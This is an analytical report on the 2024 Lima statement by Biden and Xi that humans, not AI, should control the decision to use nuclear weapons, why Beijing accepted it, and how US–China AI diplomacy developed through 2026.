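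Sullivan implied that China had changed its position, since the American position had not changed and an agreement was possible in 2024 but not in 2023. He may have avoided saying so because he wanted Beijing to keep its commitment, and no government likes a foreign official to announce that it has given way. But his answer is not proof. China may never have objected to the principle and may only have been waiting for a better time to accept it. The Chinese government could have settled the question, but its foreign ministry did not immediately respond to a request for comment, Dawn reported.

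Sullivan signaled no concession on export controls, Beijing's main complaint about American AI policy. Xi had raised the controls with Biden, who again defended them. Sullivan said the administration would support them until the end of its term and urge Trump's team to continue them.

A reporter then asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would implement the agreement on AI, or anything else from the meeting. "No, obviously not," Sullivan replied, saying that an incoming administration was "not in the business of providing us assurances about anything" and would make its own decisions. He said that Biden, who had recently met Trump, had carried no messages between Trump and Xi. Sullivan expected some of Biden's work to survive because "everything doesn't get thrown out." He said this might happen in relations with China and with American allies, but did not single out the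 nuclear sentence.

A signed joint statement would not have legally bound Trump either, but his officials would have faced diplomatic consequences for disowning one. They could abandon a line in Biden's readout simply by not repeating it.

The Biden administration repeated it at least once more. On 19 December Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a UN Security Council meeting on AI and said that Biden and Xi had affirmed that "only humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. Blinken added the word "only", which makes explicit what the Lima wording implies, that a machine should not share control of the decision with a person. His paraphrase could not change what China had accepted. Blinken gave the subject one sentence in a long list of American efforts on AI.

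### How Beijing presented the sentence

The Chinese readout mainly records what Xi told Biden. The nuclear sentence comes near the end, after Xi's seven lessons, his statements on each dispute, Biden's assurances, the seven guiding principles and a paragraph on channels of communication. The readout then ends with the presidents' assessment of the meeting and the names of two officials who attended, Cai Qi and Wang Yi.

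The ministry put what each president had said first and what they had agreed on afterwards, so any shared result would have come in the last part. The sentence's late position therefore does not necessarily mean that Beijing thought it unimportant, although AI and nuclear weapons came last even within that part. The White House readout put areas of cooperation before most of the complaints, and this order alone gave the sentence a more prominent place.

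The spokesperson's overview gave the nuclear clause a higher status, placing it in the part introduced as the "common understandings achieved at the Lima meeting". The Chinese term for "common understandings", 共识, also means "consensus", and the ministry uses it for the seven guiding principles. It is the closest the Chinese government came to Sullivan's word "agreement". The spokesperson then turned to the differences between the two sides, beginning with Taiwan. Beijing therefore presented human control as a position the two presidents shared, not as an American request that Xi had listened to.

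However, the overview also quotes the spokesperson as saying that Xi met Biden "upon request", which presented the meeting as one the Americans had asked for. The first readout does not include this phrase. Sullivan told reporters, more light-heartedly, that the presidents took turns as host, and that Biden had gone to Xi's hotel because Xi had come to California the year before. The two accounts are compatible, since one side can ask for a meeting and the other can host it. But with Biden about to leave office, it suited Beijing to present Xi as granting a favour.

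Xinhua issued a separate short story about AI, and the central government put it on its English website, so Beijing was not trying to hide the nuclear sentence. But the story's headline and first paragraph were about international cooperation on AI, and the nuclear sentence came in the second paragraph. Most foreign editors led with the nuclear sentence instead.

Chinese officials said little about the agreement afterwards. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 18, 2024* (2024), a transcript published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers a briefing held two days after the meeting. When state television asked about Xi's trip to Lima, Lin replied with Xi's three proposals for the Asia-Pacific economy and did not mention nuclear weapons. None of the reporters in the transcript asked about them either, though several represented foreign news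 organisations.

Three days later, the Russian agency RIA Novosti gave Lin a better opportunity by asking him about a remark by Thomas Buchanan of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. Buchanan had said that the United States did not want a nuclear war but, if one occurred, would want to keep part of its arsenal to deter other adversaries afterwards. Lin accused Washington of an "outdated mindset" of seeking hegemony, criticised its new nuclear forces, extended deterrence and missile deployments, and called on it to make "drastic and substantive cuts" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 21, 2024*, 2024).

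Fu Cong and Sun Xiaobo had taken this position for years. Lin did not mention that the two presidents had just agreed on one way to make nuclear war less likely. But the question practically invited him to attack American policy, and few spokesmen would have answered it by praising cooperation with the United States. His answer is better evidence that China had not changed its general view of nuclear arms control than that it regretted the Lima sentence.

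Wang Yi had negotiated with Sullivan for a year and a half and sat in on the Lima meeting. He had two obvious occasions to mention the result, the first being his briefing on Xi's trip to Latin America, which is summarized in Xinhua's *Wang* (2024). Wang spoke of eleven days, nearly 40 events and more than 60 cooperation documents, and called the opening of a Chinese-built port at Chancay the key highlight of the visit to Peru. On the meeting with Biden, he said both presidents had stressed the importance of the relationship and Xi had restated China's positions on issues such as Taiwan. The report does not mention AI or nuclear weapons in connection with Biden, but it is a summary, so Wang may have said more.

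Wang's annual foreign policy address is stronger evidence, because the ministry released the text. In *Riding the Trend of the Times with A Strong Sense of Responsibility*, delivered in Beijing on 17 December, Wang (2024) listed what China and the United States had achieved that year: progress on narcotics, law enforcement and climate change, an extension of their science and technology agreement, and support for each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations. He also recalled the Lima meeting and Xi's seven lessons and four red lines. He did not mention human control of nuclear weapons, which Blinken cited at the Security Council two days later.

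Wang included the part of the Lima passage about the UN resolutions on AI but omitted the part about nuclear weapons. Elsewhere in the speech he mentioned China's own AI resolution again, describing it as help for developing countries. Beijing liked to present itself in that role, and an audience of Chinese foreign-policy experts would have recognised it. He may also have seen little use in publicising a result achieved with Biden when his message was about how China hoped to get along with Trump.

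In his speech, Wang counted two rounds of "strategic communication" with the United States in 2024. That count matches his known meetings with Sullivan and suggests that the two men held no further formal session between August and Lima.

This suggests that Beijing was willing to be held to the sentence but did not consider it an achievement worth celebrating. The evidence is thin, because it comes from a few press conferences and speeches in which other subjects were more pressing. Beijing may also have been silent because Xi's own ideas took precedence. Wang's speech gave more space to the lessons and red lines that Xi had personally put forward than to any agreement with Washington.

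### Two common errors

The Lima meeting did not produce a joint statement, though people often describe the result as one, and sometimes as one that the leaders signed. Both governments issued joint statements when they wanted to. Their climate envoys had issued three during Biden's term, as an official mentioned on the background call. Four days after seeing Biden, Xi signed one in Brasília with President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on relations between China and Brazil.

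When discussing drugs, the same American official said the two governments had recently made "joint but separate" announcements about the arrest of suspects whom the United States had indicted. The phrase also fits Lima, where each government published the same commitment in its own document. The ministry could therefore drop the words on AI risk in the morning and restore them by noon, which it could not have done with a text that both sides had issued.

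The Chinese government made the same commitment in its own name, though some early reports attributed the sentence only to the American side. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024), for example, has "White House says" in its headline, which was careful reporting by journalists working quickly.

The other error concerns what the presidents agreed to, which was that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Digital Watch's *Biden and Xi reach agreement to restrict AI in nuclear weapons decisions* describes an agreement "to prevent AI from controlling nuclear weapons systems". *USA and China*, from the German technology news site heise online, has nearly the same description below its headline, although the article itself begins with the correct one. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear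 weapons* (2024) reported that neither country would turn over control of nuclear weapons to AI programs. GZERO Media used the headline "China says no to AI-powered nukes".

Taken literally, these phrases describe a much wider promise than the Lima sentence, though some are accurate enough for a headline, and Sullivan encouraged them by speaking about handing "control of nuclear weapons" to AI. If a president ordered a launch and software then chose the missiles' flight paths, or changed them on the way to avoid defences, the Lima sentence would be respected because a person made the decision to use nuclear weapons. An agreement to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons systems would forbid using software in this way.

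GZERO Media's article confused matters further by referring to decisions "to deploy" nuclear weapons. In arms control, deploying a weapon usually means placing it with operational forces, ready for use. The Lima sentence does not cover such decisions, which governments make in peacetime over months or years.

The text does not commit the two countries to keeping AI out of nuclear command and control altogether, though many people think Biden and Xi promised this. UN Secretary-General António Guterres came closer to that position at the Security Council in December, when he called the integration of AI with nuclear weapons "particularly alarming" and said that it must be avoided "at all costs". Even the broader Seoul document, as GZERO Media quoted it, called for human control and involvement but did not call for armed forces to do without AI.

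The White House readout and the spokesperson's overview also contain evidence against this interpretation. Right after the nuclear clause, both record that the presidents wanted military AI to be developed prudently and responsibly. The presidents expected their armed forces to keep developing it, and neither text exempts the forces that handle nuclear weapons.

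## Why Beijing agreed

No Chinese official has publicly explained why Beijing accepted the Lima statement. The foreign ministry came closest when it listed the statement among the "common understandings" from the meeting, but it gave no reason. Twelve days later, Wu Qian, a defence ministry spokesman, said that military ties between the two countries should be a cornerstone of stability and that their armed forces had kept up some dialogue through several difficult years, according to China Daily's *China-US military should serve for stability between both nations* (2024). Neither remark concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons.

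The evidence has to come from elsewhere. Two of Biden's officials have described Beijing's attitude, Chinese scholars have written about what such a pledge is for, and the dates, probably the best test, rule out some explanations. Sullivan was already pursuing the pledge before the Woodside summit, but Beijing did not agree until a year after it. A motive that China's leaders had all along might explain why they were willing to agree, but it can't explain the delay.

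### Sullivan's account

The fullest American account is an article by Sullivan that Asialink, a centre at the University of Melbourne, republished in January 2026. He writes that the pledge took more than a year to negotiate, though it may look like low-hanging fruit because it would be hard to find a reasonable person who wanted to hand nuclear weapons to AI. With the Chinese government, he writes, "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit". He attributes the delay to Chinese scepticism about American proposals to reduce risk and to Russia, which had opposed similar language in international bodies.

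In May 2026, Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* that Chinese officials naturally view any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". He thought Xi and Wang were more open in private. Both seemed to understand that AI was serious enough to require some cooperation, and he believed that "at a conceptual level" they had a conviction about it and authorised it. But they felt much less urgency than the Americans did and expected the process to take a long time. They were more interested in spreading AI through China's economy, and American talk of systems escaping human control struck them as rather abstract.

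This explains more about why Beijing was slow to agree than why it agreed. The conviction Sullivan describes was about cooperation on AI in general, and he did not say that Xi or Wang felt strongly about the nuclear sentence. He also has an interest in describing the negotiation as long and hard, since that makes a short sentence look like a bigger achievement. Still, his remark about traps is easy to believe, because Chinese officials had been calling American nuclear proposals ploys since at least 2020. He is also the only one of the two principal negotiators who has talked about the negotiation.

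Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the National Security Council, largely agrees with him. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation published as Trump arrived in Beijing in May 2026, Gewirtz described the Biden team's efforts to put AI safety on the presidents' agenda. He said the Chinese were unreceptive at first because they were unhappy about export controls and did not want such a conversation in the middle of a race over AI. They later became willing to talk because they saw that the world was looking to the two most powerful countries for leadership and that talking had little downside for them. Gewirtz would not say which reason mattered more, or whether the Americans "wore them down or won them over".

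He too was speaking of AI safety talks generally. But he gives reasons for a change of mind, which Sullivan mostly does not, and the slow shift he describes under repeated American pressure fits the dates well. Beijing ignored the idea in 2023, still rejected the American policy in June 2024, and accepted a short version of it in November.

### A pledge that cost little

Keeping machines out of the launch decision suits the way China's leaders already control their weapons. Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, has taken part in several unofficial US–China dialogues on nuclear stability. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2026), he writes that the agreement aims to stop "other people or machines" from making unauthorised decisions, and so to secure the national leadership's "absolute control of nuclear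 weapons". He treats a computer that launches a missile and an officer who launches one without orders as the same problem. Xi chairs the commission that commands the nuclear forces, so he gives up nothing by agreeing to keep humans in control.

China's no-first-use doctrine may also make the commitment easier to accept. According to Jiang, some Chinese experts believe that the doctrine makes nuclear command much less complex and reduces time pressure. A government that plans to retaliate only after an attack has less need for software that reacts in seconds. This argument weakens as China prepares to launch on warning, but even then its leaders would presumably want to give the order themselves.

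The pledge also left China free to use AI in the rest of its nuclear system. Early in 2025, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) published *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of America's AI armament on China–US strategic stability") in a journal of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. Citing the Lima meeting, they recommend that China and the United States jointly promise human control of nuclear weapons. They also recommend that China use intelligent technology to improve its military systems, including early warning and command. They see no contradiction between the two recommendations, since better warning would give leaders more time to decide and make a mistake less likely.

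Ding and Jiang also don't think that a human decision is much of a safeguard by itself. They expect leaders in a nuclear crisis to depend on AI whatever the rules say, because people under pressure trust machines too much and have too little time to check them. Their examples include a Carnegie Mellon University project that cut the time for a decision from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds, and an Israeli targeting program used in Gaza, whose operators said they did little more than approve its output. At least some Chinese specialists therefore understood that the Lima sentence ruled out very little.

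Saltini and Pan (2024), two specialists at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, reached a similar view within three weeks of the meeting. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, they argue that ruling out an AI that seizes control of the weapons does little about the real danger, which is that software errors will mislead the people who decide. They add that there is "no simple way to verify" such promises. China's standing objection to inspection and disclosure therefore did not arise. McGuire thinks the subject was uniquely easy. He says nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one", because he can think of no other military capability for which both governments would willingly forgo the advantages of AI.

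All this is good evidence that the pledge required little of China, but it would have required just as little in November 2023. Xi already commanded the nuclear forces, no first use was already China's policy, and a promise made at Woodside would have been no easier to verify than one made at Lima. If Beijing had considered only what the pledge required of it, the South China Morning Post's story would have been right.

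Beijing may have found the pledge easier to accept as its wording narrowed, which would explain both the delay and the agreement. Sullivan's first public proposal covered command and control as well as use. In the summer of 2024 Chhabra still described the American position broadly, saying in a remark quoted by GZERO Media that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon". Perhaps Beijing refused these wider versions, as it may have done with the Seoul document, and accepted the narrow Lima wording when the Americans offered it. But this is an inference from public statements, and the Americans could have been offering the narrow wording in private from the beginning.

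### AI instead of arms control

Beijing may have found it easier to agree because the statement on human control was raised as an AI issue. Sullivan first proposed the idea publicly in a speech about nuclear dangers, and newspapers reported it as arms control, for example in Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. China had refused to join such talks for years. By the Lima meeting, the idea had moved from arms control to AI. In the White House readout, which the German monthly Blätter reprinted as *Biden und Xi betonen die Notwendigkeit* (2024), the list of work the presidents reviewed covers counternarcotics, military communication, AI risks, climate change and exchanges between the two peoples, but not arms control.

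The change let China accept the sentence in November without appearing to go back on its suspension of the arms control talks. Before the Beijing summit of May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) argued that AI offered a similar opportunity, because the presidents could still make progress by comparing their fears of how it might escalate a nuclear crisis.

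This explanation accounts for the timing better than the argument that Beijing gave up little by agreeing. At Woodside, the two governments had only just agreed to talk about AI. A year later, they had met in Geneva and sponsored each other's resolutions at the United Nations, so Chinese officials could treat the sentence on nuclear use as another result of that work.

The AI label does not fully explain why Beijing agreed. The pledge that reporters expected at Woodside was also about AI, and the label did not help then. AI was also tied to the dispute over chips, which had made Beijing reluctant in the first place. McGuire warns that the Chinese government would regard any agreement to limit its AI capabilities as a form of arms control, which is close to Sullivan's point about traps. If they are right, calling something an AI agreement would not by itself make it acceptable to Beijing.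 The Lima sentence more likely escaped this suspicion because it did not limit any capability China was known to want.

Unofficial talks may have made the subject familiar. The Brookings Institution's *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits the agreement to groundwork laid over five years in its dialogue with Tsinghua University on AI and national security. The university's security studies centre, Tsinghua CISS, counts 14 rounds between October 2019 and June 2026, and each side published three studies of AI terms. After years of arguing over definitions, the participants could presumably tell their governments what the other side meant.

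However, Brookings is praising its own project, and neither institution has shown that anyone in the Chinese government acted on its advice. The dialogue was also four years old at the time of Woodside. In a comparable effort in 2021, Chinese and American institutes published a joint report on the danger of cyberattacks against nuclear command, but Jiang writes that its points "were not reflected in US-China policy outcomes".

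### Credit for leading on AI

China wants other countries to see it as a responsible leader in governing AI. Xi presented his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and Chinese diplomats have cited it ever since, including in a submission on military AI to the United Nations after Lima, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*. In that submission, China asks all countries, and major powers above all, to be prudent and responsible, to ensure that humans control the relevant weapon systems, and not to seek absolute military superiority through AI. China would have found it awkward to give other countries this advice while refusing to say that humans should decide on nuclear war.

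Some Chinese scholars want China to lead for a more competitive reason. Ding and Jiang argue that by leading the writing of rules for military AI, China can gain more say over the subject and so restrain the United States from using AI to preserve its dominance. The rules they suggest include strict human supervision of AI in nuclear weapons systems and a ban on fully autonomous ones. They worry that American software will find China's missile bases and submarines, which would threaten China's ability to retaliate. They treat human control as something China should press on others, rather than as the trap Sullivan describes. However, they were writing after Xi had accepted the principle, when a Chinese academic had good reason to approve of it.

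The Seoul summit may have added some pressure. China's absence from the list of endorsing countries had produced unflattering headlines, and the sentence the two presidents agreed on gave China a response. It also made China one of two powers, with the United States, settling a question for the world, the kind of leadership Gewirtz thought had appealed to Beijing.

This is plausible, but the negotiation was already about ten months old when the Seoul summit opened, so the summit can at most have hurried it along. No Chinese official is known to have complained about the headlines. An even bigger difficulty is that Chinese officials barely mentioned the sentence afterwards, when a government that had agreed to it for the credit would be expected to claim it.

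### A result for a departing president

One possible explanation is that Beijing wanted to settle the matter with the Biden administration, which had been asking for the agreement. The timing fits, perhaps too neatly, since Lima was the last time Biden and Xi would meet as presidents.

Beijing may have agreed because an administration with two months left could not follow up by asking China to define human control, describe its command system or accept a second, harder principle. For officials who feared that a small American request would lead to larger ones, this was the safest time to agree. No source reports that anyone in Beijing reasoned this way, but it would explain why China agreed so late despite the deep suspicion Sullivan described. Goodwill towards Biden is a weak explanation, since he had little left to offer in return and Sullivan was promising to keep the export controls to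 the end.

On this explanation, Xi also wanted to look steady to the next president. He told Biden that China was ready to work with Trump's administration, according to Dawn's *Xi says China ready to work with Trump administration for 'smooth transition'* (2024). Sullivan said Biden had stressed in the same meeting that stability was essential in this "time of transition". An agreement on avoiding nuclear disaster gave both men a respectable way to show that the relationship could survive the change of administration.

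But if Xi had a message for Trump, it was the four red lines that he said Washington must not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and its right to development. According to the state broadcaster CCTV, he called them "the most important guardrails and safety net" for the relationship. Guardrails had been the Americans' word, and Xi used it for limits on American policy. Chinese officials repeated the red lines in the following weeks and hardly mentioned the nuclear sentence. There was also little reason to think Trump would value a result Biden had negotiated.

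The transfer of power cannot explain how the negotiation began, because Sullivan and Wang were already discussing the idea in 2023, when Biden was running for a second term. At most, the election explains why the two sides finished in November 2024 instead of leaving the matter unresolved.

### Xi's own approval

Only Xi could have authorised a statement in his own name about China's nuclear weapons. Sullivan believes Xi authorised cooperation on AI risk more broadly. An agreement on nuclear use would have concerned at least the foreign ministry and the armed forces, and according to American officials, Chinese ministries were bad at getting one another to act.

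Xi may have overruled officials who were blocking the sentence. The diplomats in the arms control talks could not answer questions about nuclear forces, and the delegation in Geneva wanted to discuss chips. Wang, who reported to Xi, made more progress than either group. Sullivan also told Schneider that he considers Xi "more improvisational" than the common picture of a leader carrying out a fixed strategy. A personal decision to accept the sentence would be consistent with that description.

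Yet there is no evidence that any ministry objected to this sentence, much less that Xi overruled one. The silence of Chinese diplomats in the arms control talks could mean that they opposed the American proposals, or that nobody had given them instructions. Xi's involvement doesn't explain the timing well either. He spent four hours with Biden at Woodside and approved the AI talks there, so if the sentence had needed only his attention, he could have approved it then.

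Xi's meeting with Sullivan in August 2024 is the only event that might support the explanation, but neither government has said that they discussed the subject. Xi's only certain contribution was his consent, and Sullivan's remark about urgency suggests that Xi was in no hurry to give it.

### Russia's place in the calculation

In Sullivan's account, Russia gave Beijing a reason to hesitate. He writes that talks between Washington and Beijing on AI and nuclear security "would open daylight between Russia and China". China had been moving closer to Russia throughout the war in Ukraine, and agreeing with Washington about nuclear weapons would make it look less united with Moscow.

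American diplomats had tended to include Russia. Sullivan had first addressed his proposal to all five established nuclear powers. When Paul Dean asked China and Russia for a declaration in May 2024, he called it "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour", according to Asia Financial's *US asks China to declare AI will never control its nuclear arms*. As long as the request went to both countries, Beijing could wait for Moscow to answer first. Once Washington and Beijing were negotiating alone, Russia could no longer block the wording, but China would visibly be acting without its partner.

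Beijing had also dealt with American nuclear diplomacy aimed at Russia. In the autumn of 2022, US intelligence officials told Biden there was a 50 per cent chance that President Vladimir Putin would use tactical nuclear weapons if Russia's lines in Ukraine collapsed. Sullivan told Schneider that Washington warned the Russians directly and asked China, among others, to weigh in. He did not say what China did. Chinese officials who remembered that request might well have wondered whether the AI pledge had a similar purpose.

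This could help to explain a year's delay, but it does not explain why the delay ended, because China's partnership with Russia was at least as close in November 2024 as it had been at Woodside. One guess is that the form of the agreement helped, since two separate readouts looked less like an alignment with Washington than a signed declaration would have. Sullivan's claim about Russia is the hardest part of his account to check, because he gives no instance of a Chinese official raising Moscow's objections.

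### What there was to negotiate

In their July 2026 Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander doubt that the two governments ever negotiated the policy itself. They note that neither made its restraint depend on the other's. Each thought it a good idea to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, for its own reasons, which were perhaps similar, and said so when the presidents met. The two sides did negotiate "the timing and context of the announcement".

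They are probably right about the weapons. The American policy dated from 2022 and would have stayed in force if China had refused. Nothing suggests that China was planning to let a machine launch its missiles, or that it changed any part of its command system because of the Lima agreement. The pledge also required little and brought no known concession in return, both of which fit their view.

The negotiation was harder than these explanations suggest. China avoids describing its nuclear command in public, so even an announcement is a commitment, which other countries can quote back to it. Chhabra said in 2024 that China had not accepted the American position. If Chinese officials privately agreed with it all along, Sullivan still had to overcome their refusal to say so. Settling the timing and context could easily have taken a year.

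Sullivan's "more than a year of negotiation" could have involved little arguing over words. He and Wang held only two known rounds of meetings between Woodside and Lima, and in each they also had to discuss Taiwan, Ukraine and technology controls. US officials could have made the request every few months, received a noncommittal answer and tried again at the next meeting. That would still have been a hard negotiation, because it required persistence.

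Both accounts are also part of an argument about what should happen next. MacCarthy and Schonander want the new US–China dialogue on AI to be an exchange of technical practices without bargaining, and they offer Lima as a possible model. Sullivan wants sustained diplomacy by senior officials and cites Lima as evidence that it can work. An early draft of the agreement would settle much of the disagreement. If the Americans first proposed something broader and the Chinese cut it back, the two governments bargained over the substance as well as the announcement. If the first draft already had the wording published at Lima, the Brookings view would look much stronger.

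### How the explanations compare

The best-supported explanation for why Beijing was able to agree is that it had to give up little. The evidence comes from what the agreed sentence covers, China's system of command and the published reasoning of Chinese specialists. Even Sullivan, who insists that the negotiation was hard, does not claim that China gave up anything it wanted. Xi's consent was certainly necessary, but the idea that he overrode his ministries is speculation.

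The most likely explanation for the timing is that China's leaders accepted the idea in principle but saw no hurry, the Americans kept asking, and Biden's last summit gave both sides a reason to finish. Remarks by Gewirtz and Sullivan together support the first two points, though mostly when discussing AI generally. The summit's effect is an inference from its timing.

The next strongest explanation is that the commitment was presented as an AI issue rather than an arms control one. This probably made agreement easier after July 2024, when the arms control talks were no longer available, but it had not been enough at Woodside. One former American official has suggested that Beijing wanted credit as a leader on AI, though China's near-silence about the agreement counts against this. Russia better explains why Beijing delayed than why it agreed. The weakest explanation is that Beijing meant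 the sentence as a signal to Trump, since Chinese officials told his incoming team a good deal about what they wanted and did not mention human control of nuclear use.

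## The statement under the Trump administration

Sullivan advised Trump's incoming team to continue the AI dialogue with China but, by his own account, found little interest. Later events support his account. In July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first on AI between the two countries under Trump. They would come more than two years after the delegations met in Geneva in May 2024.

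Sullivan's advice concerned the dialogue, and the Lima statement did not need further meetings to stay in force. But Sullivan, who had kept raising the subject with Wang Yi, had worked on the statement with him in the strategic channel, which ended when Sullivan left office in January 2025. Wang stayed on as foreign minister, but anyone in Washington who wanted to build on the statement would have needed a new way to do it.

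The two governments focused on tariffs for most of 2025. Trump and Xi met that autumn at an air base in South Korea. The commitments the governments still cite from those months are about trade, such as Chinese soybean purchases and the results of talks in Kuala Lumpur. In its submission to the United Nations on military AI, China continued to ask other countries to maintain human control of weapons in general.

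The presidents met three more times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. After the third meeting, an American official announced an agreement that resembles the Lima statement but does not mention nuclear weapons.

### Beijing in May

Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026 was the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists the results as an initial Chinese order for 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, renewed access for American beef and poultry, and new boards to manage trade and investment. It does not mention AI or human control of nuclear weapons. It mentions nuclear weapons only to report that both leaders agreed Iran cannot have one and want North Korea to give up its own.

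On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in response to a question that the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

After Woodside, the White House explained the purpose of the AI talks, while the Chinese text stayed vague. This time the American fact sheet left the talks out. The omission may not mean much, because the White House wrote the fact sheet for "American workers, farmers, and industry", and a dialogue with no date is hard to present to them as a deal. Guo spoke in familiar terms about promoting AI's development and improving its governance for the common welfare, and did not mention its dangers.

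Both governments also adopted a new phrase in Beijing, agreeing to build a constructive relationship of "strategic stability". In nuclear policy, the term usually means a balance in which neither side would gain by striking first. But Trump and Xi use it to describe the whole relationship, including trade and drug enforcement, so it does not show that they had resumed talks about nuclear weapons.

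*What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists run from Stanford University, describes the promise of the new channels as uncertain. In July MacCarthy and Schonander warned that the mismatch between delegations that they blame for the outcome in Geneva could happen again. They also listed questions the governments needed to settle for the dialogue to start well: who would attend, how to treat open-source models, whether China should have access to American models, how the talks related to chip controls, and when to bring in other countries.

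None of those questions is about nuclear command and control. Reports of the planned September talks also mentioned the risks of the two countries' most advanced models and the tensions from their competition. Nuclear command and control had been one of Washington's main aims for AI talks in 2023, but by 2026 the main worry was the models themselves.

### Washington in September

Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September for a three-day state visit, at a time of unusual public alarm about AI. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in the preceding weeks a researcher at the AI company Anthropic had resigned in protest over safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had also slowed his company's development. On the day Xi arrived, heads of AI companies briefed the UN Security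 Council on the technology's risks.

In his opening remarks on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". Trump had told reporters in Ireland that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins." He had also posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took the post as a sign that he still opposed guardrails.

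The two countries had partly exchanged positions. In 2023 and 2024, American officials had pressed for a commitment to human control and Chinese officials had held back. Now Xi was talking about human control at the White House, in front of a president reluctant to restrict AI. Xi had little to lose by doing so, since the leading companies were American and any slowdown would give Chinese firms time to catch up, though he may still have been sincere.

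Xi's phrase is close to the one from Lima, but he was talking about how countries develop AI, not about who decides to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep its AI research under firm human supervision and still connect its missiles to an automatic launch system without AI. Xi also did not say who should control AI or at what point, so his words commit nobody in particular.

The White House published its results late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) printed the two passages on AI together. They match almost word for word, as the two governments' versions of the nuclear sentence did after Lima. Both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue "to exchange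 views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November. The word "next" implies that officials had already held a first exchange, presumably the one planned for September.

One conspicuous difference is the name of the subject, which the White House called "Super Intelligence", or SI, because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) used the American name for the talks. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that the two presidents had agreed to use Trump's term. But the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, and Xi was still using that term in November.

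This is a trivial matter but a useful warning. The White House reported an agreement between the presidents that Beijing neither confirmed nor acted on. Xi may have nodded politely or said nothing when Trump raised the subject.

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the full Chinese list, which does not mention human control of nuclear use. It also omits Xi's remark about human control of AI, so that remained his own statement rather than a shared result. In an unnumbered final paragraph, the two armed forces agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

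The memorandum and the incident channel are closer to what American officials had wanted for years than anything Beijing accepted under Biden, apart from the contacts it restored after Woodside. The incident channel could also matter for nuclear weapons. If an AI agent broke into a military network without orders, for example, the government under attack might mistake the intrusion for the start of a war, and a quick explanation from the other side could help. But neither government defined an "incident", and the armed forces had promised only to finish their memorandum.

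CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs in Washington, although analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, was more doubtful. She told ABC that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI as a means of competing, which makes it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together.

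### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, China, during that year's APEC summit. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an agreement on military AI, which he counted among the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him at length.

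Bessent described the agreement in three ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version is far broader than the other two. A rule covering "any" military decision would apply even to a drone choosing its route or a ship's gun firing at an incoming missile, and both countries use weapons that do such things faster than a person can approve them. The later versions cover only "major" actions, which two presidents could much more plausibly accept. Bessent did not say what counts as major.

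He did not mention nuclear weapons in the quoted remarks, but his agreement would implicitly cover a nuclear launch, which is a major military action. It would also cover a large conventional attack, which the Lima statement does not. However, "involved" is weaker than "control". An officer who approves a target list after glancing at it for a few seconds is involved in the decision, even though software has made most of it.

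In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese readout, Xi says the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The readout presents this as Xi's view, and none of the remarks it attributes to Trump are about AI. It does not mention military AI or nuclear weapons. The only agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for the two countries' relationship.

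| Occasion | What humans should control or take part in | Nuclear weapons named | Who said it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Both governments, in matching readouts |
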